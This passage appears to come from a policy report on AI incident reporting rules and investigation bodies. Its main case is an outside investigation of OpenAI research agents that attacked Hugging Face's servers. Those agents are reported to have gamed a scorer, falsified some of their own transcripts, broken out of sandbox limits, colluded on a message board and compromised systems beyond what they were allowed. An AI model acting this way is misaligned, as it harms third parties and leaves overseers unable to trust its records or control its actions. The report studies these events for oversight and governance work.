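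The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", but the act does not explain how large an increase is material. OpenAI could argue that cheating on a test is very far from killing 50 people. A critic could reply that agents able to take over a major company's systems in under 13 hours while falsifying their own logs had shown exactly the combination the legislature feared.

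At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports 16 days later, so there was much less public evidence of deception when he spoke. The office kept its position in September, when a spokesperson told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair description of the law, but it does not directly address the fourth item.

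The New York and Illinois laws would probably give the same result, since their definition is nearly identical. Their shorter deadline of 72 hours would have made little difference, because OpenAI announced its part in the attack a day after discovering it. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI waited about four weeks before telling the Australian agency, so it would have missed even California's 15-day deadline if a rule like that had covered the breach.

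It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act requires developers to report the attack. Fischer and Presta think the act's definition of a serious incident arguably excludes it because it did not cause any of the listed harms. Two counterarguments are plausible. The agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. The theft of private code might also be serious harm to property. Neither counterargument is conclusive, because the act does not define "serious".

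The Commission interprets the term more broadly. Its guidelines, which are not binding, count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, which makes sense only if developers are expected to report them. On that reading, a signatory that learned of its role on 20 July would have had to report by 25 July. OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, which judged the information insufficient and opened an investigation. But because the definition is unresolved, a developer that didn't want to disclose a breach could argue that it had no duty to report it.

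The SEC rule would have applied only to a listed company that judged the attack to be material to its own investors. State breach-notification laws would apply if the agents exposed the kinds of personal information those laws cover, and the duty to notify people would then fall mainly on Hugging Face. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customer data.

The attack plainly meets the federal definition of a control incident. The events of 26 May and 27 June, when OpenAI staff saw agents getting around the limits of their sandbox, also meet it if OpenAI counted those actions as significant. But the agencies published that definition three months after the attack, and nobody has to use it.

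The table compares the rules and demands that were in place in early December 2026.

| Rule | Does it cover the Hugging Face attack? | Who receives the report | Does the public see it? | Must anyone investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Officials say no; the deception item is arguable | Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised, aggregated information, from 2027 | No, but the office must review it |
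| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Disputed | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not by right | No |
| SEC rule | Only for a listed company that finds it material | Investors | Yes | No |
| State breach-notification laws | Only if it exposed certain personal data | The people affected, and sometimes regulators | Not necessarily | No |
| White House task force's demand | It would cover a similar attack now | Federal officials, through a system still in development in mid-November | Not necessarily | No |
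| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Yes, but it came later and is voluntary | The three agencies | Not necessarily | The guidance asks the developer to |

### Where to set the threshold

GovAI's September brief proposes that mandatory reporting rules apply to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In California, adding near misses would probably matter more. SB 53 already applies to unreleased models, with only one exclusion for evaluations, but most internal incidents don't have to be reported because nobody gets hurt.

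If a lower threshold had required OpenAI to report the warnings it missed, the state might have learned of them before the company's agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. With a 15-day deadline, a report on what staff saw on 26 May would have been due by 10 June, but a report on the 27 June warning would not have been due until 12 July. A 72-hour deadline would have moved the second report up to 30 June. Even then, an official would have had to understand the report and persuade OpenAI to stop the test, which the company's own responders had seen no need to do when they looked at the June warning.

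There is a good case for keeping the threshold high. If each of the tens of thousands of episodes that Axios described in September required a report, a state emergency office would be overwhelmed and could miss the few that mattered. The paperwork would also leave developers' staff less time to work on the failures themselves. Serious harm is easier to define in law than a "significant" uninstructed action, so companies can more easily tell when they have to report.

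Developers can still share other information with officials when the threshold for mandatory reports is high. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary briefings, in which a developer might tell officials about a new capability or early results from its own tests. Wei and Heim, who examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, consider voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds. Under this arrangement, the law would require reports of the worst events, and companies would share the rest informally.

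The experience of 2026 counts against relying on voluntary reporting alone. It served Australia badly in the Medicare case, and it works least well with a developer that has decided to disclose less, which is when a legal duty is most needed. Mandatory reporting may currently be producing no reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An absence of reports could mean that companies are ignoring the law or that no incident has met its definition.

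A rule could also partly solve the volume problem by requiring prompt reports when an agent leaves the developer's network, enters someone else's system or disables monitoring, but only periodic totals for failed attempts. That would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach without requiring a separate report for every failed escape. Developers would still have an incentive to look less hard for incidents. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act already gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and suggest making reporting less burdensome. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports.

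Changing the threshold would probably take new legislation, because SB 53's annual review covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Gavin Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI, which opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, has called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

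The act could also lead to broader reporting duties through federal guidance. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to California's reporting requirements if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose the alternative would break California law by failing to follow it. If the October guidance qualified, it could become binding on that developer, including the parts that cover near misses. Few companies would choose the broader duty without some other advantage, such as reporting to one government instead of two.

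Even with more reports, the incidents might still go unexplained. GovAI therefore also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on which data developers must preserve for those investigations.

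## Investigators invited in by the developer

No law required an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI allowed one. On 29 July 2026, eight days after announcing its part in the attack, the company agreed terms with METR and Redwood Research. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood started work at OpenAI's offices that evening, and their 91-page report came out on 26 August. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI gave them access voluntarily and did not have to make so much detail public.

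The best argument for letting developers invite their own investigators is that work can begin as soon as both sides agree, without a dispute over legal powers. A developer can also choose people who already study how agents misbehave, and they may see records that the victim of an attack does not have. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But it did not have the agents' written reasoning, which was in OpenAI's records.

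### The investigation METR wanted

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement. It wanted developers to log incidents systematically and examine the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. In May, its *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to internal models and non-public information for that report.

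According to The Decoder's summary of the proposal, an investigation should first establish the extent and nature of the misbehaviour, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. This also includes whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which investigators cannot determine from any record of the incident.

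The investigation should then look for root causes. If agents had often cheated in training by looking through other agents' files, and had been rewarded for it, closing the server they used in July would not remove the habit. METR therefore wanted investigators to ask whether specific training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

To answer these questions, outsiders would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar events. METR thought ablation tests would help too. These remove part of the training data to find out how it influenced the model's behaviour. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

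### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to the narrower kind. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions in its scope:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' main actions, and in what order?
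4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, and the answer was informative, although the request might look self-serving because it directs attention to a test that other people designed. Contrary to its designers' intent, an estimated 30–40% of the programs in ExploitGym cannot be exploited through the weakness that the agent is told to use. An agent with an impossible task searches widely for a way to cheat. It may look for other versions of the software on the internal package server, Artifactory, where it can find the other agents' message board.

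The plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators reported gaps in their data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August. By the end, they had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the main message board. OpenAI had copied about 20 million files and folders from that part of the server, and the 1.2 million were those that began with the marker agents used for messages. Most were fragments of longer files. Put back together, they made more than 70,000 messages and files. An OpenAI researcher helped the investigators check the remaining 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

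Nobody could read all this in six days. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits from OpenAI worth roughly $400,000 and used them to run AI models that did most of the reading. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators warned this could weaken their work. OpenAI also raised the limit on their use of its models from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last.

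### What the later visits changed

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with only about 285 transcripts. They learned during the second visit that OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. The sample doesn't reliably show how common the behaviour was, because it is less likely to include agents that stayed out of the attack.

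For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected these more simply, by whether the agent had interacted with the main message board during the period. This gave the investigators a much better basis for describing the whole group. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

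The extra visits also corrected a misreading of the word "PHASEONE", which appeared often on the board. The investigators had taken it for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but on the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name. That agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. A report written after two days could have missed how much this agent did to coordinate the projects aimed at fooling the scorer, from which the attack later grew.

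Wijk and colleagues were able to check OpenAI's claim that the final set was nearly complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Many transcripts had small gaps, so the records captured a bit over 90% of what the agents did there. Any outside investigator could use the same check when a developer chooses which records to hand over, if there is a second source to compare them with.

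The investigators handled missing times similarly. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly reconstruct this with the time and computing power available. They estimated the times themselves and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### What the public learned

The investigation filled some gaps in OpenAI's own report, which had omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt but do not reproduce it. It told each agent to use one specified weakness in the target program and said that any other approach would fail, so the agents were not told to win by any means available. They also received requests from one another on the board, which some may have treated as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases,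 but the investigators could not pursue this because it was out of scope.

The report also explains why agents that could already produce the correct answers attacked Hugging Face. They wrongly expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained the answers, so they tried to learn how it worked. OpenAI had described the agents as looking for solutions. A company that accepted that explanation might respond by hiding its answer keys better, which would not have helped here.

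The investigators found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, obvious tests, though the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. When agents explained why they wanted to alter their transcripts, they always said it was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

That finding matters to the dispute over the deception clause in California's reporting law. OpenAI could say that the agents were deceiving a scoring program. A regulator could reply that OpenAI relies on the same transcripts to find out what its agents did, regardless of why the agents altered them. The legal question remains open, but without the investigators both sides would be arguing from OpenAI's summary.

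### What the terms left out

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later.

These dates exclude two important events. In late May, a month before the period began, OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board. After the period ended, agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems, until a monitoring alert on 19 July. The missed warning of 27 June falls within the dates, but none of the seven questions covered OpenAI's response to it. OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs were all out of scope. The investigation therefore could not address why nobody stopped the agents, which is the largest gap in OpenAI's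 own account.

The table compares the access that METR proposed in July with what the investigators had in August.

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI in August |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that made up the other 95% |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
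| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| Tests of what caused the behaviour in training | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Not having the research model seriously limited the investigation. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that had just helped break into another company was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the test with a different prompt or a solvable task to see whether the model's behavior changed. Encrypting a model does not destroy it, so a later investigator might still be able to run it under secure conditions.

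OpenAI also had some control over the text. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version of the report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases, but readers cannot check whether the paraphrases are fair. OpenAI also redacted some context about how it had trained and used the research model, which is what outsiders know least about.

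The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is valuable, but it applies only to the seven questions. OpenAI published its own report the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their work is not an endorsement of it.

### Dependence on goodwill

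In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents, a difficulty for every investigator in their position. They say this influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, but they stand by their substantive claims.

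The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, and it should affect how people read the report. The facts are probably reliable, because the investigators explain their methods at length and point out their own errors, but the emphasis is harder to trust. If a sentence about OpenAI seems mild, a reader cannot tell whether the evidence justified it or the investigators wanted to be invited back. An air accident investigator has a legal right to examine the wreckage, and so has no such reason to be gentle with the airline.

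Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more broadly that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work. METR says that it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses those that remain.

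The point about authority is the strongest of the three. METR could hire more people or move to another building, but neither would give it the power to stay after a developer asked it to leave. The point about social ties is more speculative, because Gyges gives evidence that the ties exist but not that they changed a conclusion.

METR and Redwood defend the investigation by saying that it set an "excellent precedent". This defence has some merit. In July no public body had a duty to investigate, so the likely alternative was OpenAI's account alone. When the investigators said that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied four times as many transcripts, though it could have stopped after the first two days if it had only wanted a favourable headline.

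But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. Hugging Face had already told the public about the break-in, and OpenAI had publicly promised to work with METR, so ending the investigation early would have attracted attention. The precedent is weaker for incidents nobody else knows about, because a developer that invites investigators to examine one can end their work with little damage to its reputation.

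Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside groups should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. This would also make it easier to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, and that a careful reader's interpretation of it should be "about as good as mine". However, the report did not include the prompts or code that the investigators used for their analysis. The remedy is also only partial, because the developer controls what the investigators may publish.

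### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a useful test case for that problem. METR has reviewed the company's claims about risk rather than investigating particular incidents, but the terms of access raise the same issues.

The reviews show that an invited evaluator can criticise the developer that invited it. In May 2026, METR said publicly that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and explained how the two versions of the review differed.

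In October METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made only minor changes to the review after hearing the company's comments.

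This was a light review based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, but it still relied partly on evidence the public could not see. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders know that METR considers the published report too favourable about the monitoring, but they cannot examine the examples.

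METR had far more access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is nearly 28 person-weeks, compared with 18 person-days on site at OpenAI. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the developer's models.

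In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say that they could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

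Anthropic's reason is plausible. Information about how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to its competitors, and publishing it could make AI development faster and more dangerous. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. A second opinion from other scientists would help most when the evidence is ambiguous.

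In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but added that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The redactions did not prevent METR from publishing that unwelcome conclusion.

These cases suggest that when investigators get deeper access, the public may see a smaller share of the evidence. A company can let outsiders see its most sensitive records because it knows it can stop them from publishing the details. The same would probably apply to an incident investigation. Finding out why training had produced a dangerous habit would require information about training methods, which the developer could withhold from the public for the reason Anthropic gave.

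### A standing invitation

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, which goes further than inviting evaluators for one project at a time. According to a passage that Gyges quotes, their role would include reporting incidents and checking whether the company kept its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

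The six METR researchers who started in October work under this commitment. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic has given them computers and office space and cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are better than those METR agreed to for the October misalignment review, before Anthropic announced the new policy.

Standing access could solve the problem of undisclosed incidents, which the OpenAI investigation did not face. Investigators who arrive after an announcement can examine only what the developer has decided to announce. A team already inside might notice an incident that the company had missed or would prefer to keep quiet, and could see records before anyone deleted them. It is doubtful that six people can do this at a company running very large numbers of agents, and their work so far has not tested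 whether they can.

Amodei's comparison with banks is weaker than it sounds. A bank supervisor acts for a regulator and the bank cannot remove the supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access, as Gyges stresses. Anthropic made its commitment publicly, though, so it would at least have to explain why it ended that access.

### If the invitations stop

If a developer stopped inviting investigators, this route would end immediately. METR and Redwood could still test released models and reanalyse what they had already published. But they could not obtain the transcripts of a new incident, and they would have no right to complain to anyone who could order the developer to provide them.

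Developers are perhaps more likely to narrow their invitations than to stop inviting investigators. A developer could allow two days and refuse to extend them, or choose dates that leave out its own mistakes. Outsiders know what was missing in August because OpenAI's agreement let the investigators publish its scope and terms. A future agreement without that clause would be a warning sign, but the public might never learn of the omission.

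Staff could also become less willing to talk. The investigators described OpenAI's researchers as forthcoming in August, but in October the company dismissed three safety researchers. One of them reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

The August investigation would keep some of its value even if developers stopped disclosing. It showed that a developer can assemble more than a thousand transcripts for outsiders, with the agents' reasoning intact, within about two and a half weeks of their first visit. Any company that later told a court or regulator this was impractical would have to explain why OpenAI had managed it. The investigators' methods are also public, including how they checked whether a set of transcripts was complete. A public body could hire the same people or others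 with similar skills, but it would need its own legal right to the records.

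## A permanent investigation board set up by law

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a legal right to the kind of evidence that OpenAI voluntarily showed METR and Redwood Research. It is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent others. It does not regulate airlines or carmakers and cannot punish them. Some members of Congress now want a similar body for AI, and between 2022 and 2025 the US government tried a weaker version for cyberattacks.

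### How the NTSB investigates an accident

The board's powers come from Title 49 of the US Code, which covers transportation. Section 1131 requires it to investigate civil aircraft accidents in the United States, even if the airline has not invited it and no official has judged the accident important enough. Aircraft operators must notify the board immediately, so it does not depend on news reports. It has more discretion over road crashes, and chooses which to investigate in cooperation with the state concerned. Its investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies unless the Attorney General finds signs of an intentional crime, in which case the FBI takes the lead.

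Investigators then take control of the evidence. Under section 1134 they can enter the site, inspect a company's records and facilities, and decide who tests a failed part, how it is tested, and who may watch. Section 1113 lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* also sets a prison term of up to ten years for anyone who knowingly removes, conceals or withholds part of a crashed aircraft. The civil penalty for breaking several other rules on aircraft accidents is at most $1,000 a day, a negligible amount for a large AI developer.

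The NTSB has only about 400 staff, so it borrows expertise through the party system. It invites organisations that were involved in the accident and have useful technical knowledge, such as the airline, the engine maker and the pilots' union. Their specialists work in groups led by an NTSB investigator. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and the board can expel a party that breaks its rules. Parties help to establish the facts and may propose conclusions, but the board's own staff write the analysis. The NTSB therefore sets the terms on which a company takes part, unlike in August, when OpenAI set the terms on which it admitted investigators.

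At the end of an investigation, the board's five members vote on a probable cause, a judgement about why the accident happened. It can include contributing factors far from the scene, such as poor training or a regulator's inaction. The president appoints the members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to one political party.

The board also makes recommendations, which nobody has to follow. The Secretary of Transportation must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board made 50 recommendations. Its final report came out in February 2026, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* (2026), which said that a new House bill addressed all 50. The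 NTSB (2026) disagreed, telling Congress that the bill would leave many of them undone, including a requirement for aircraft to carry a particular collision-warning technology. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, called the bill's requirements "watered-down" (TTNews, *NTSB's Homendy*). In March the board thanked the committees' leaders for accepting its technical help and said it had received a revised text, according to a later NTSB (2026) statement. The board could not order anyone to install the equipment, but its objections seem to have helped change the bill.

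Section 1154(b) bars the board's reports from civil suits for damages over the accident. The current federal regulation, the eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions*, applies this ban to the report that contains the board's determinations, including the probable cause. It defines the investigators' factual report separately, and litigants can generally use that one. Parties still dispute the boundary between the two. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which a court excluded a report even though one side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible. Victims can still sue, but they have to prove their case with other evidence, and the board can name a cause without deciding who owes damages.

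### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Three days later, the local police released dashcam footage in which Herzberg seemed to emerge from darkness just before the impact. Someone who saw only that video might reasonably have thought no driver could have stopped in time.

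The NTSB decided to investigate, and it obtained the car's sensor and software data, video of the operator, Uber's test procedures and interviews with staff. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did:

- 5.6 seconds before the impact, the system detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle. It then switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber had also not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.
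- 1.2 seconds before, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.
- 0.2 seconds before, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car.
- 0.02 seconds before, the operator began to steer. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg.

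The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving so that the two companies' systems would not interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash for the investigators, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. Uber also tested its revised software on the same events and found that it would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The companies ran these simulations themselves, but the results addressed how a different set-up might have changed the outcome, which METR and Redwood could not test at OpenAI.

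The board also explained the decisions behind the test. Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could check on video whether operators were watching the road, but rarely did. Its self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. The board found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It named Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona for insufficient oversight of such tests.

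The report included an organisational explanation, which the public accounts of the Hugging Face attack lack, though some readers might think it put too much blame on the operator and too little on Uber.

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. Uber made these changes before the NTSB's final report, after Arizona had suspended its tests and while it was under heavy public pressure, so the NTSB was not solely responsible for them.

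The board had less success with the federal government. It recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, require companies to submit a safety assessment before testing automated cars on public roads. The agency did not make these assessments mandatory in response, although it ordered companies to report crashes in 2021.

The full investigation took 20 months, which would be a long time to wait for an explanation of an AI model's behaviour because the developer might have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB published a preliminary report after about two months, which established that the car detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact and that Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking. The NTSB can also issue urgent recommendations at any stage.

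### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government has tried to adapt this model to computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in 2021, and it started work in 2022 within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Its part-time members came from government and private companies, and it had no subpoena power.

Officials also had more influence over the Cyber Safety Review Board's choice of cases than they have over the NTSB's aircraft investigations. Biden's order told the board to begin with the campaign in which Russian hackers spread malicious code through SolarWinds software. Its first report, in July 2022, instead covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software library. A second report, in 2023, examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies with fairly simple methods.

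The board's best work was its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China had obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials that gave them access to email accounts, including those of senior US officials. Microsoft cooperated. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

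The review also corrected the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft published a post explaining how the hackers had probably obtained the key. In November it admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. This shows that an official body can achieve a lot without a subpoena if the company is willing to talk, and why outsiders should not treat a company's first explanation as settled.

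Some officials and lawmakers wanted to give the CSRB a basis in law. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have done this while keeping the board inside the department. In 2024, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, Representative Ritchie Torres proposed a similar law "so that no future presidential administration could abolish it", according to The Hill's *Torres pushes for cyber security reform after Crowdstrike meltdown*.

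Congress passed neither proposal. In January 2025 the new administration ended the memberships of all DHS advisory committees, including the CSRB. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that had penetrated US telephone companies, and it never published its findings. Companies could refuse to help the CSRB, and an administration could dismiss its members if it disliked an investigation.

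### Proposals for an AI board

Senator Ed Markey's bill, introduced in September 2026, would create a board closer to the NTSB. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the bill would establish a five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint members to five-year terms with Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts. It would not assign legal fault or liability.

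The board would examine hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal regulation. These criteria would leave out some 2026 cases. The Medicare portal belongs to a foreign government, and the model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police did not hack anything. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and it is debatable whether it counts as critical infrastructure, although the board might cover that attack through its supply-chain work. An agent that disabled its developer's monitoring without attacking anyone else might not qualify either. The federal definition of a control incident would be a better basis for the board's jurisdiction because it can cover all these events.

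A bipartisan proposal followed, which DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series of tech outages*. The connection with outages suggests that the board would have a wider purpose than explaining why agents misbehave. Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers. Support from both parties gives the bill a better chance of passing than Markey's Democratic bill had. But the board could still turn out much like the CSRB unless the law lets it compel evidence and choose its own cases.

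Other bills use similar language to describe quite different bodies. The AI Risk Board in Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would not investigate incidents, although Warner called for NTSB-style panels on cyberattacks after the SolarWinds breach. The board would sit within NIST, develop ways to identify dangerous capabilities, and write best practices for developers. Some of its members could work for developers, though they would have to disclose their interests and stay out of decisions that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. A separate part of the bill would let companies, researchers and others voluntarily and confidentially tell NIST about incidents. The bill's definition of a safety incident is broad enough to include many near misses, but this part would not require developers to report them.

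Two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's announcement in July. According to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, it would let DHS order companies to act against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. An emergency order could stop an incident but would not explain it. It might even destroy evidence if it required a developer to delete a model, so investigators would need a copy first.

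The table compares the two existing or former boards with the two proposals whose powers are clearest.

| Board | Legal basis | What it examines | Can it compel evidence? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Statute | Civil aircraft accidents, selected road crashes and other transport accidents | Yes | Probable cause and recommendations |
| CSRB, 2022–2025 | Executive order | Selected major cyber incidents | No | Findings and recommendations |
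| Markey's proposed board | Bill of September 2026 | Agents' hacks of federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses and wider weaknesses | It could subpoena witnesses | Reviews that do not assign legal fault |
| Warner's proposed AI Risk Board | Bill of July 2026 | Dangerous capabilities and industry practices | Not for incident investigations | Evaluations and best practices |

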